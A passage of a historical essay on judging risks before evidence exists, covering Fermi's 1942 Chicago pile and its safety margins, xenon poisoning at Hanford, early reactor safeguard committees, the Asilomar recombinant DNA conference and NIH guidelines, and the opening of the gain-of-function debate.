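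This was more of a review than the ignition question got before Trinity. Still, the reviewers were part of the project and needed the result, and Compton had already made the decision they were considering. In Atomic Archive's account, nobody suggested waiting a few more weeks for the Argonne buildings.

### What Fermi could measure

The reactor, which the physicists called a pile, was a stack of about 385 tons of graphite bricks with some 46 tons of uranium and uranium oxide in lumps between them. The graphite slowed the neutrons so that they were more likely to split uranium.

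Fermi's safety argument depended on the reproduction factor, k, which is the number of neutrons in one generation of the chain reaction divided by the number in the generation before. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Some neutrons leak out through the surface of a pile, but a larger pile loses a smaller share of them, so k rises as the builders add material. The size at which k reaches 1 is the critical size.

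His group had measured k on piles too small to sustain a reaction. They built about thirty of these in all, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982). In each measurement they put a source of neutrons near the bottom of a square column of graphite and uranium, and recorded how quickly the neutrons thinned out towards the top. Uranium that multiplies neutrons makes them thin out more slowly. The value of k for an endlessly large pile of the same materials is then approximately

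k = 1 + L²(2π²/a² − 1/b²)

where a is the width of the column, b is the height over which the neutron count falls by a factor of about 2.7, and L measures how far a neutron travels before something absorbs it. Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, a wartime report that stayed secret until 1951, gives the results. One column had an effective width of 257 centimetres, a b of 62.7 centimetres and an L² of 712 square centimetres, so k came to 1.032. Purer graphite raised it to 1.039, and uranium metal in place of oxide to about 1.07. A big enough pile would therefore work, though without much to spare.

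The second part of the argument was that the reaction would grow slowly enough to control. Most of the neutrons from a fission come out at once, and if they alone drove the reaction, it could multiply many times over before anyone could respond. But a small percentage come out later, from the radioactive fragments of the fission. When k is only just above 1, the reaction cannot grow without these delayed neutrons, which slow it down. Fermi's finished pile had a k of about 1.0006 with every absorber removed, and its power doubled roughly once a minute. With one of the control rods a centimetre from the balance point, the power took about four hours to change appreciably.

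Power that doubles every minute grows about a thousandfold in ten minutes, so somebody had to watch the pile. But the safety rods needed only about two seconds to enter it, which left plenty of time to stop the reaction. This was true only while k exceeded 1 by less than the fraction of neutrons that were delayed. Beyond that, prompt neutrons alone could sustain the reaction, and no rod or person would have been quick enough to stop it. Fermi's argument therefore required that nobody exceed the critical size by much, so the team had to know what that size was.

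Fermi used measurements taken during construction to predict the size at which the pile would become critical. Uranium gives off a few neutrons spontaneously, and the closer a pile is to critical, the more it multiplies them. Every night the crew left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the growing pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive it had become. Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius, R, by this activity, A. As the pile approaches the critical size, A grows without limit, so R²/A falls towards zero. He could therefore predict the critical size by extending a curve through the measured points to zero.

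| Layer | Foil activity, A (counts per minute) | R²/A |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

The curve met zero at about the 56th layer. The crew stopped at the 57th.

The original design called for a full sphere of about 75 layers. According to Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's official report on the bomb project, the pile became critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. Fermi concluded that his group's estimates of k from the small piles had been too low by 0.003 or 0.004.

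The designers feared that the pile would not work, so they overestimated how much material it would need. This error increased the risk of an accidental start, because a crew that relied only on the design would have passed the critical size with about eighteen layers still to add. The crew caught the error from its nightly counts long before it mattered. Well before the pile neared the critical size, the crew also kept strips of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, in it and removed them once a day to check progress. Any one strip was enough to hold the finished pile below critical.

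### 2 December 1942

On the evening of 1 December, the physicists Walter Zinn and Herbert Anderson measured the pile after the last layer went on and were certain it would sustain a reaction once the rods came out. They had agreed not to start it without Fermi, so they locked the rods and went home.

The Department of Energy's account of the next day, written by two government information officers, is based on interviews with more than a dozen of those present. At 9:45 Fermi had the electrically driven rods withdrawn, and shortly after ten Zinn pulled out an emergency rod called Zip and tied it to the balcony rail. That left one rod, which George Weil worked by hand from the floor of the court. At 10:37 Fermi told him to pull it out until 13 feet remained in the pile. The counters clicked faster and a pen traced the rise on a chart. Fermi pointed to where the line would level off, and it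 levelled off there. Weil pulled the rod out another foot, then another six inches, and each time the count rose and settled as Fermi had predicted.

At about 11:35 an automatic safety rod slammed into the pile with a loud crash because somebody had set its trigger too low. Fermi said he was hungry and sent everyone to lunch.

They resumed after two o'clock. At 3:25, Weil pulled the rod out another foot, and Fermi told Compton that this time the trace would keep climbing. He worked out the rate of increase several times on his slide rule, found it constant, and announced that the reaction was self-sustaining. (Anderson later put the moment at 3:36, which became the official time.) The reaction stopped at 3:53, with the pile having produced less power than a torch bulb. In the Department of Energy's version, Fermi called for Zip and Zinn put it in. According to Fermi's own report, the automatic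 safety device cut in when the power reached about half a watt.

At each small step, Fermi predicted what the instruments would show if he understood the pile, so an unexpected reading would have appeared while the reaction was still dying away by itself. A team that takes small steps without such predictions learns only that nothing has gone wrong yet.

Fermi backed up his understanding of the pile with several ways to shut it down. Any of three separate detectors could release all the rods, and weights would pull the safety rods in. If those failed, Norman Hilberry stood by with an axe to cut the rope holding an emergency rod. If the machinery failed altogether, three men on a platform above the pile were ready to flood it with a cadmium solution. According to Argonne National Laboratory, Hilberry said afterwards that he had felt "silly as hell", since everyone knew the science was right.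 The engineers who built the controls explained in an appendix to Fermi's report that they had made them so elaborate because they did not know how the pile would behave.

The National Park Service's *Chicago, IL* correctly states that the pile had no radiation shield and no cooling, but its claim that the experiment had "no safety features" is wrong, because the pile had safety rods. Nearly all the emergency measures worked by putting a neutron absorber into the pile, and none would have protected the neighbourhood once a large release had begun. The best protection against that was the low power, because a reactor accumulates radioactive material in proportion to the energy it has released, and a pile that runs for minutes at half a watt accumulates very little. On 12 December Fermi ran it at about 200 watts and went no higher, to keep the radiation outside the building well below the accepted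 dose.

### The surprise at Hanford

The next reactors were far larger. The chemical company DuPont built three at Hanford, Washington, to make plutonium, relying on physics from Chicago. Each was to run at 250 megawatts, more than a million times the highest power of the Chicago pile. Hilberry compared this jump to going straight from a toy electric motor to a power station, whereas the makers of real motors and generators had scaled up in modest steps and dealt with problems as they appeared.

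Fermi put the first piece of fuel into the B reactor on 13 September 1944. Just after midnight on 27 September, it began to run at a higher power than any earlier chain reaction. Atomic Archive reports no trouble for about the first three hours. Then the reaction began to fade, and it kept fading as the operators pulled out the control rods one by one until none was left in.

Hilberry, who was there, described the search for the cause in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Norman Hilberry’s Interview (1965)*. The staff suspected a water leak, because the reactor could tolerate very little stray water, or that a saboteur had put a neutron absorber into the cooling system. They sent scrapings from the insides of the tubes to be analysed, but found nothing. Around midnight the reactor began to recover by itself.

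The recovery suggested that the reaction was making its own poison, which built up while the reactor ran and decayed when it stopped. Fermi and John Wheeler, a physicist working with DuPont, both concluded this during the night. Wheeler inferred from the timing that there must be two substances, a radioactive parent and a daughter that absorbed the neutrons. He recalled in Web of Stories' *That Xenon and Iodine Business* that he checked the chart of nuclei on his wall and found that iodine and xenon fitted perfectly. Fission produces the iodine, which decays over some hours into xenon-135.

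Wheeler had been worrying about this kind of effect. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Dale Babcock's Interview (1986)*, Babcock, a DuPont chemist, recalled Wheeler calculating that a fission product would matter only if its cross section for absorbing neutrons exceeded about 150,000 barns. The largest measured until then was about 50,000, which seemed to leave a threefold margin. Xenon-135 turned out to have a cross section of about 3.5 million barns, some seventy times the previous record.

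There had also been an earlier chance to find the poison. Babcock and Wheeler visited the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to look for signs of such a poison in the way it started up and shut down. The operators had not calibrated their instruments for this because it had not seemed important, and the visitors found nothing. Babcock thought he had the authority to insist on proper measurements, but he did not want to make enemies of people he had to work with. Four decades later, he still didn't know whether he had been right. A letter in Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* states that nobody could have observed the poison at the lower power of the earlier reactors. If that is correct, insisting would not have helped; otherwise, the project had a useful intermediate stage but failed to take the measurement needed to benefit from it.

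### The extra tubes

The reactor recovered because it had room for extra fuel. The Chicago physicists had designed it with 1,500 fuel tubes, but DuPont had built it with 2,004. The operators could load more of them to make up for the neutrons the xenon absorbed. The first batch of irradiated fuel came out on Christmas Day.

Accounts differ about who deserves credit for the reactor's spare capacity. It usually goes to George Graves, DuPont's assistant technical director. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Control Room* includes a comic poem in which he roars at his colleagues to leave something to spare in case the Chicago physicists were wrong: "The longhairs may have missed". Graves thought this story was partly myth. In the museum's *George Graves's Interview*, he said that Chicago had asked for some additional tubes, and that he and his superior, Crawford Greenewalt,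 had insisted on keeping a 10 per cent reserve on top of the revised design. A letter in Physics Today credits another DuPont engineer, Hood Worthington, with a one-third margin, which was normal practice in chemical plants.

Alvin Weinberg, who later wrote about trans-science, had worked on the 1,500-tube design. In *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*, Weinberg (2004) explained that Compton had limited the designers to 200 tons of uranium when it was scarce, but that much more was available by the time DuPont arrived. He had heard that Fermi was the first to suggest 2,004 tubes and that Graves made the decision.

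The accounts agree that nobody added the tubes because of xenon. Babcock remembered presenting the case for the extra tubes to DuPont's manufacturing managers one Saturday afternoon, when the shield blocks the fuel had to pass through were almost ready to ship. He told them that instruments needed extra holes, that the aluminium tubes were slightly thicker than planned, and that every such change absorbed a few more neutrons. A reserve, he argued, would be like money in the bank. The managers were only half convinced, and Babcock was unpopular with them for some time afterwards, but they agreed to the change after the manufacturer said it would take about a week.

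Some of the Chicago scientists had complained that DuPont was too cautious, and they had a reasonable argument. They believed that Germany might be ahead and that every day counted. In this case, the week was cheap. Babcock estimated that without the extra tubes the reactor would at first have made at most 100 grams of plutonium a day instead of the planned 250, and Hilberry feared that production might have taken ten or even a hundred times as long. (The Physics Today letter goes further and calls the reactor inoperable without them, but both men who were at Hanford thought that it would have run at a lower power.)

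DuPont's reserve allowed for the unknown better than Wheeler's calculation did. Wheeler had identified the right kind of danger, but he could estimate its likely size only from the absorbers that physicists already knew. The reserve required no such estimate because it would cover a loss of neutrons from any cause. However, it was large enough only by chance. According to the letter, the reactor settled at steady power with about 1,950 of its roughly 2,000 channels in use, so a somewhat stronger poison would have exceeded the reserve.

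A margin also protects against error in only one direction. The extra tubes at Hanford compensated for an unforeseen effect that weakened the reaction. If the effect had strengthened it instead, more fuel would not have helped, and the operators would have depended on the control and safety rods. Hanford was lucky that the worst error in its physics threatened to delay plutonium production rather than harm people nearby.

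### A committee to imagine accidents

After the war, the government made this sort of judgment routine. In June 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the bomb project, set up a Reactor Safeguard Committee of leading nuclear experts. Edward Teller, who had first raised the ignition question, chaired it for six years. The members, who were part-time consultants, reviewed each reactor's hazards and advised the Commission's general manager.

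Teller, like Häfele after him, ruled out trial and error for reactors, so possible accidents had to be worked out on paper. The committee asked the designers of each reactor to imagine the worst possible accident and show that their safeguards would prevent it. The members then tried to think of something worse, and if they found a plausible accident that the designers had missed, they judged the analysis inadequate. From 1951 the Commission also required a written report on the hazards of each planned reactor, covering its site, its safety mechanisms and the damage to expect if they failed.

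This put the burden of proof on the builder, which Compton had avoided in 1942 by not asking for permission. It also made someone responsible for finding possibilities the safety argument had missed. But the method could find only accidents that a committee member could imagine, and excellent physicists had failed to imagine how large the effect of xenon poisoning would be. The committee's first engineer objected to the whole approach. He told Teller that safeguards should come from experience rather than theory, and that reactors were too new for anyone to establish any. He resigned after one meeting, citing other duties.

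The committee could not veto a reactor. The commissioners reserved the decision on how to balance safety against the rest of the programme, and they were wary of giving the committee's opinion too much weight. The committee was still influential enough to annoy people, and Teller's friends called it the "Committee for Reactor Prevention". In 1950 the Commission created a second committee to consider matters such as the population and property around each site, and in 1953 it merged the two into the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards.

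The safeguard committee also published a rule that based the exclusion distance, the radius around a reactor within which the public may not live, on the reactor's power. More powerful reactors needed more empty land. Distance is a valuable safeguard because it gives some protection whatever goes wrong inside the reactor. However, an exclusion distance is "not an exact quantity" and does not usually provide complete safety, according to a document in the files of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It reduces the danger at the boundary and allows some time to move people away.

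The rule became awkward once companies wanted to build power stations near the cities that would use the electricity. According to the same document, the solution was to put a containment vessel around the reactor where it could not be built far enough away. Such a vessel might withstand four times the expected pressure, but the document does not treat it as strictly equivalent to distance.

Experience did little to replace judgment in these years because so little went wrong. In *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors*, McCullough, Mills and Teller observed that there had been essentially no reactor accidents with serious consequences. Another regulatory document held by the NRC cites the lack of data as a reason for not setting specific criteria for reactor sites, and calls choosing a site a complex matter of judgment. Analysts did not try to estimate a full set of accident probabilities until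 the Reactor Safety Study.

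## How did biologists set rules for recombinant DNA without evidence of harm?

Edward Teller's reactor committee imagined accidents for the government agency responsible for the reactors. In 1973, molecular biologists began to do something similar for their own experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources), but they did it in public and halted some of the work while they argued. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes the basic method. A researcher cuts open a plasmid, a small loop of DNA from a bacterium, adds a piece of DNA from another species, and puts the loop back into a bacterium, which copies the foreign DNA whenever it divides. The added piece usually makes up less than a thousandth of the bacterium's DNA.

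Biologists had no quantity that would show how close an altered microbe was to causing an epidemic, so they couldn't build a bounding argument. Among the physicists before them, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could compare energy gains with losses, and Fermi could measure how close his pile was to critical.

### From one experiment to a moratorium

In 1971, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to combine bacterial genes with the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He later planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Berg that June to object. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the *E. coli* step that autumn.

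Researchers knew something about SV40 because some lots of early polio vaccine, which manufacturers grew in monkey kidney cells, had accidentally contained it. In January 1973, about 100 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to review the hazards of tumour viruses. The available information on several million vaccine recipients showed no change in their cancer rates. This was reassuring about the virus itself, but the vaccine had not exposed anyone to gut bacteria carrying the virus's genes.

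Participants at the same meeting argued about how much risk was worth taking. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Francis Black of Yale warned that safety precautions would reduce the number of research grants and delay the control of cancer. He thought some risk was acceptable even if five or ten people died. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, answered that the people who died might have no connection to the research or share in the fame.

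Alarm spread more widely that June, at a conference on nucleic acids in New Hampshire. Herbert Boyer described an enzyme that made it far easier to join DNA from different sources, and somebody called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." Two researchers asked the organisers, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. On the last morning, the remaining participants voted to send a letter asking the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem, and to publish the letter. It warned of new plasmids or viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature".

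The Academy asked Berg to lead the study, and he gathered a small committee in April 1974. According to Time's *Doomsday*, he had been shocked to find that some scientists who requested plasmids were planning the kind of tumour-virus experiment he had given up. Norton Zinder, a geneticist on the committee, reportedly told the others that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do such experiments.

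In a July 1974 letter to the leading scientific journals, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to hold off from two kinds of work. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They acknowledged that they were relying on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk".

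The moratorium had no legal force. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It was easy to observe in some respects, because it covered only part of the field and was due to be reconsidered at a meeting a few months later. Boyer and his collaborator Stanley Cohen, who had the most to gain from carrying on, had signed the letter. The committee had also kept the list of experiments short partly so that others would accept it, according to Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from AI. The episode is therefore good evidence that scientists can pause briefly without being forced to, but it is weak evidence of whether they would accept a long or broad ban.

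### Who went to Asilomar

The international meeting took place at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg chose the final list of about 150 scientists, some 90 of them American and the rest from a dozen other countries. Most came from universities and public laboratories, and a few from companies such as Merck and General Electric. Sixteen reporters attended on condition that they publish nothing until the meeting ended. A handful of lawyers also came, and most of them spoke on the third evening.

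Nobody at the conference represented the public, laboratory technicians or any other organised group. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, later regretted the absence of "ecologists with a global point of view". On the third morning, the scientists received an open letter from the activist group Science for the People. The signatories, who included bacterial geneticists, asked them to continue the moratorium until the public had a say, arguing that molecular biologists could not be trusted to regulate the work wisely on their own. Fredrickson notes that the conference never formally discussed the letter.

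The organisers also left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. They must have known about public concern over the second, since *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how widely the press was already discussing "human genetic engineering" by 1973. Berg and David Baltimore, another organiser, told Grace that the meeting succeeded largely because they kept it to scientific questions. One working group nonetheless added a statement urging an international treaty against military uses.

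A less obvious gap was in expertise about infection. Many molecular biologists had come from chemistry or physics and had little training in handling germs. When a group of them presented its safety proposals, Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in intestinal epidemics, demanded a show of hands from members who had worked with organisms that can cause epidemics. The members sheepishly admitted that they probably had too little such experience.

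### Containment matched to conjecture

Participants at the Asilomar conference could not say how likely an experiment was to cause harm, so they ranked kinds of experiment by how dangerous they seemed and required stronger barriers for the more worrying ones. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) conceded in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that estimating the risks would be "difficult and intuitive at first", and set out four levels of containment.

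| Level | Conjectured hazard | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Small, and possible to assess accurately | The ordinary rules of a clinical laboratory, such as lab coats and no eating |
| Low | A new kind of organism, but no sign that it would be appreciably more harmful | Restricted access and safety cabinets for work that creates a fine spray |
| Moderate | A significant potential to cause disease or disrupt the environment | Gloves, air pressure that draws air inwards, and microbes that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
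| High | Possibly severe harm to staff or the public | Air locks, showers, treated waste, and rigorously tested microbes that cannot spread |

An experiment that combined DNA from bacteria known to exchange genes in nature needed only minimal containment. If the species did not ordinarily exchange genes, the experiment needed at least low containment, because it would produce a new kind of organism. The rules applied a natural-analogue argument to one class of experiment at a time. Biologists knew little about how often genes moved between species, which weakened the argument. They later learned that such movement is common, so the analogy would have justified looser rules than they were willing to write.

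The scheme relied on two kinds of barrier. Physical containment kept microbes inside the laboratory with cabinets, filters and careful working practices. Biological containment meant using bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory, and plasmids or viruses with the same limitation to carry the DNA into them. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, promoted this on the second afternoon, and by the next morning a group of virus specialists had sketched a safer carrier. Berg and colleagues expected such organisms to make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude".

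Biological containment had the further advantage that researchers could test it safely. They could find out whether a feared hybrid was dangerous only by making it, but they could test whether a weakened bacterium survived outside the laboratory before putting any worrying DNA into it.

The ranking itself had a much weaker basis. The working group on DNA from animals and other higher organisms feared that a transferred gene might make a toxin, make a bacterium more virulent, or infect a plant or animal directly. It put experiments on random fragments of such DNA in its highest class, and considered mammalian DNA especially suspect. Fredrickson judged that the group applied its complicated hierarchy of precautions arbitrarily. The ranking often restricted the experiments most likely to show whether it was right. The conference also decided that scientists should not yet do some experiments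 at all, including those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

### How the scientists reached agreement

Three working groups had been asked to bring draft proposals, and they disagreed about how cautious to be. The plasmid group produced a long and strict classification. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg feared its recommendations "crystallizing into legislation". Watson called for ending the moratorium without imposing such restrictions, and Singer immediately asked him what had changed in six months.

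The virus group had misunderstood the timetable and wrote its report on the Sunday night before the meeting. Every member except Andrew Lewis, a young NIH virologist, thought that most experiments could go ahead under the existing rules for moderately risky tumour viruses. Lewis wrote a minority report, which said that work with animal-virus DNA should wait for safer carriers. A day later the group issued a unanimous report that endorsed biological as well as physical containment, which brought the group much closer to his position.

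On Wednesday evening, the lawyers gave the scientists a different reason to agree. Alexander Capron and Roger Dworkin were both law professors. Capron told the scientists that public bodies would insist on having a say. Dworkin explained how courts might hold researchers liable if someone was hurt, and said the secretary of labour might have final authority over laboratory rules. Grace reports that Dworkin's talk frightened many listeners. The lawyers offered no new evidence about bacteria, but they made failure to agree look risky. Fredrickson writes that the scientists resolved to unite, and that the organisers realised that night's statement had to be definitive.

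The organizers handed out their draft statement on Thursday morning, with a deadline of noon. Berg hoped to avoid votes, but Brenner proposed a vote on one sentence: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Nearly everyone raised a hand in favor. People then argued over details, and one man shouted that his working group's statement had "been prostituted". As the lunch bell rang, Berg called for a vote on the whole text. Cohen protested that he couldn't support wording he had not seen. Only four or five people voted against it, including Cohen, Lederberg and Watson.

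The show of hands overstates how far the scientists agreed about the risk. They voted in public and under time pressure. The organisers could submit the text whatever the result, and they edited it again after the vote. Grace also cites a complaint, based on the recollections of Cohen and Boyer, that people had been afraid to speak their minds. The vote does show that almost everyone preferred these rules to no agreement.

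### The NIH guidelines

The new NIH advisory committee, made up of 14 scientists, met the next day and adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules. After several drafts, it approved full guidelines in December 1975. Fredrickson, who had become NIH director that year, surprised the committee by insisting on a public hearing. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he admits that he had "barely heard of restriction enzymes", the cutting tools that had made the research possible.

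Commenters on the proposed rules again raised the burden of proof. In the *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the biologist Robert Sinsheimer warned that people could stop making a pesticide such as DDT but could not recall escaped organisms. Daniel Callahan argued that scientists had no moral duty to do this research but had a duty to do no harm, so they should lean toward caution when uncertain. The NIH required precautions before anyone had shown that the research was dangerous, but it did not ask researchers to prove that their work was safe.

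The NIH announced its guidelines for recombinant DNA research on 23 June 1976 (NIH, 1976). They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, a notice in the US government's official journal. Talbot describes four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. The guidelines prohibited some experiments and required a combination of physical and biological containment for each kind they allowed.

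The NIH rules at first applied only to laboratories that the NIH ran or funded, but other federal agencies soon adopted them. The rules were not law, but an agency could enforce them on the researchers it paid (Congressional Research Service, 1982). This gave the agencies a practical way to stop most academic scientists from doing experiments that broke the rules. Companies did not have to follow the rules but appear to have done so.

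Asilomar did not calm the public. According to Time, newspapers that had paid little attention before ran frightening headlines, and Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings two months later. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached the floor of either house. Scientists lobbied hard against them. Berg (1979) told one senator that he was "unalterably and unequivocally opposed" to any federal, state or local law regulating the research.

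### The Cambridge review board

In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), called for a six-month halt to research at the P3 and P4 levels at both universities and appointed a review board of residents. The members were a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, a nurse, a social worker, a community worker, an engineer, a physician and a professor of urban policy. None knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand.

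The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board in Massachusetts heard more than 75 hours of testimony. In January 1977 it recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the city council adopted its report the next month. Other towns and the states of New York and Maryland also made the guidelines mandatory.

The Cambridge board suggests that people without technical training can reach a workable decision if they have months to study it. In 1942 Compton had kept the Chicago pile secret from the university's president, partly on the grounds that a lawyer could not judge its hazards. The board's members still depended on experts for the biology, so their agreement with the NIH only weakly confirms that its rules were right. But they did not need the experiments for their careers, and they reported to a council that had already stopped the research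 once. Nobody with both that independence and that power had examined the Chicago pile or the Trinity test.

The six-month delay led to only a few extra restrictions, which critics could hold against the board. But the residents could not have known this outcome at the start, and a board certain to approve the work would have been of little use to them.

### Evidence replaces conjecture

The NIH committee began revising the guidelines in January 1977, about six months after their release. That June, specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to assess *E. coli* K-12, the strain most laboratories used. They agreed that it was harmless and that adding foreign DNA could not make it cause disease.

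Some of this reasoning was available earlier. At Asilomar, Anderson and a British colleague had presented evidence that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, and the plasmid group's report had included relevant calculations, but the debate moved too quickly for people to absorb them. Fredrickson regretted that the people who wrote the guidelines had lacked advice from infection experts, who better understood how improbable an epidemic from K-12 was. In Harvey Brooks's terms, scientists could not yet answer the question in 1975, but part of the delay came from not consulting these experts.

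Experiments added direct evidence. Researchers tried to establish a specially weakened strain of bacteria in rats and mice that had no gut bacteria to compete with it, but found none of its cells alive for up to two months afterwards. Two NIH scientists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, planned to test the risk of putting a mouse virus's DNA into bacteria. Opponents sued to stop them, but in March 1978 a federal court refused to block the experiment.

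The results were mixed. Critics of further relaxation saw the mouse-virus results as a warning, and Stuart Levy found that disabled bacteria survived in people at higher levels than expected. The rules depended on those bacteria dying, so Levy's finding showed that the designers had overestimated one of their barriers, though it did not show that the bacteria caused harm.

Some early supporters of caution changed their minds. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist, had answered the 1974 letter with a 16-page memorandum that argued for tighter restrictions. By 1977, when he wrote a letter about the proposed legislation (Curtiss, 1977), he considered experiments with K-12 harmless and wanted looser rules for them.

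The rules changed more slowly than people's opinions. The original guidelines included no procedure for revision, and Fredrickson says they stayed almost unchanged for two and a half years while the science advanced. The NIH published proposals, held hearings, and sent a 136-page document to more than 2,500 people. The revised guidelines, which took effect in January 1979, lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted the least worrying ones. They also added non-scientists to the national committee and required each institution's safety committee to include at least two outsiders.

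The revision also gave anyone the right to propose a change, and the NIH then amended the rules about every three months. Talbot reported in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant DNA clones without any demonstrated hazard. The early part of that record is hard to interpret, since a lack of accidents under strict containment might mean either that the organisms were harmless or that the barriers worked. The record became stronger evidence of safety as laboratories relaxed the precautions and still saw no harm.

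### Foresight or a narrow agenda

Supporters regard this as responsible foresight. Scientists warned of a danger in their own work before anyone was hurt, gave up experiments they wanted to do, and accepted rules that could be loosened as they learned more. Fredrickson thought the affair had led to "dangerous overreaction and exploitation", but he defended the first step because uncertainty about a risk is itself a reason for caution. Berg also valued the side effect that newcomers from other fields had to learn basic laboratory safety.

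The historian Sheldon Krimsky was more critical, complaining that the conference assessed only experiments its participants wanted to do and ignored commercial uses and deliberate misuse. Those who judged the risk also stood to gain if the work continued, and many wanted to keep outsiders from regulating it. Berg, Watson and Singer noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments safe while doubting other people's. Pollack, who had made the original telephone call, admitted to Grace that he would probably have explained away his worries if his own research had been at stake.

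Grace takes neither side. She finds that the feared accidents were close to impossible, but that scientists still dispute whether anyone should have known this in 1975. She also asks whether the rules would have helped if the danger had been real. Suppose that organisms escaped about once a month and better procedures halved the rate. If the organism caused a brief stomach ache, the rules would halve the harm, but if it could destroy civilisation, they would only delay the disaster by about a month. Matching containment to risk therefore works well for moderate harms, but it works for the worst ones only if the barrier almost never fails.

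She also doubts that the participants would have stopped a large part of their field if the evidence had looked somewhat worse, given how strongly many of them believed in scientific freedom. The record doesn't show whether they would have, because they never faced that choice.

The critics' case is strongest on misuse. Self-interest does not seem to have distorted the laboratory rules much, since Cambridge's residents, who had no stake in the research, accepted nearly the same rules as the scientists. But the conference had set weapons aside, and the good safety record of ordinary laboratories doesn't show that this was wise. Baltimore told Grace that in 2015 natural organisms were still more promising as weapons than artificial ones. This was fortunate, because nobody at Asilomar had worked it out in advance. Misuse later became a central issue in disputes over gain-of-function research.

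Grace asked whether people could prepare for AI risks in a similar way. She found that both hazards were new and hard to learn about safely by trial and error. But the biologists had the support of many of the most respected scientists in their field and were dealing with experiments they could do immediately, while most of the AI safety work she had in mind concerned dangers at least fifteen years away.

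About 300 people gathered at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary. In Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), Capron recalled scientists queuing for a payphone in 1975 to tell colleagues about the new techniques. He said they had come to discuss dangers but were "mostly worked up about how exciting it will be to do the work". Curtiss remembered the 1975 meeting as unique because researchers were evaluating how their own work would affect society.

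Michael Imperiale, a biologist at the University of Michigan, thought it had been right to bring the experts together in 1975, because so few people could do the work. He now believes that researchers should not decide alone, and he finds it hard to imagine such a meeting succeeding when the tools are cheap and widespread. The organisers had invited many younger scientists, including Kate Adamala, who had recently joined a call for a moratorium on mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. John Marken, a researcher at the California Institute of Technology, pointed out that some engineered microbes are now meant to live outdoors, for instance to repair cracks in concrete. The biologists who set the 1975 rules assumed that recombinant organisms would stay in the laboratory, so the rules offer little help with organisms that people intend to release.

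## Why did the gain-of-function reviews leave experts divided?

In some gain-of-function research, scientists deliberately make a microbe more dangerous, whereas the biologists at Asilomar feared doing so by accident. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a July 2026 news report, defines the field as the study of infectious agents or toxins that scientists alter to increase their ability to cause disease, spread or infect new hosts. Supporters say this work helps scientists predict how viruses will evolve and design vaccines in advance. Critics fear that a few of the experiments could start the kind of pandemic they are supposed to prevent.

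Between 2011 and 2026, American officials repeatedly reviewed the risk of gain-of-function research and paid for a more formal analysis than anyone had made before the Trinity test, the Chicago pile or Asilomar. Experts still disagreed about how large the risk was and which experiments the government should fund.

### From a publication dispute to a funding pause

In 2011, scientists announced that they had made a bird flu virus that could pass between mammals, and two groups wanted to publish such work. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government on biological research that could be misused, first recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. It changed its mind in 2012 after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared that June.

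The board considered the matter after the viruses had been made, so its advice could affect only how many people learned to make them. A decision about whether to do the experiments at all would have had to come before they were funded.

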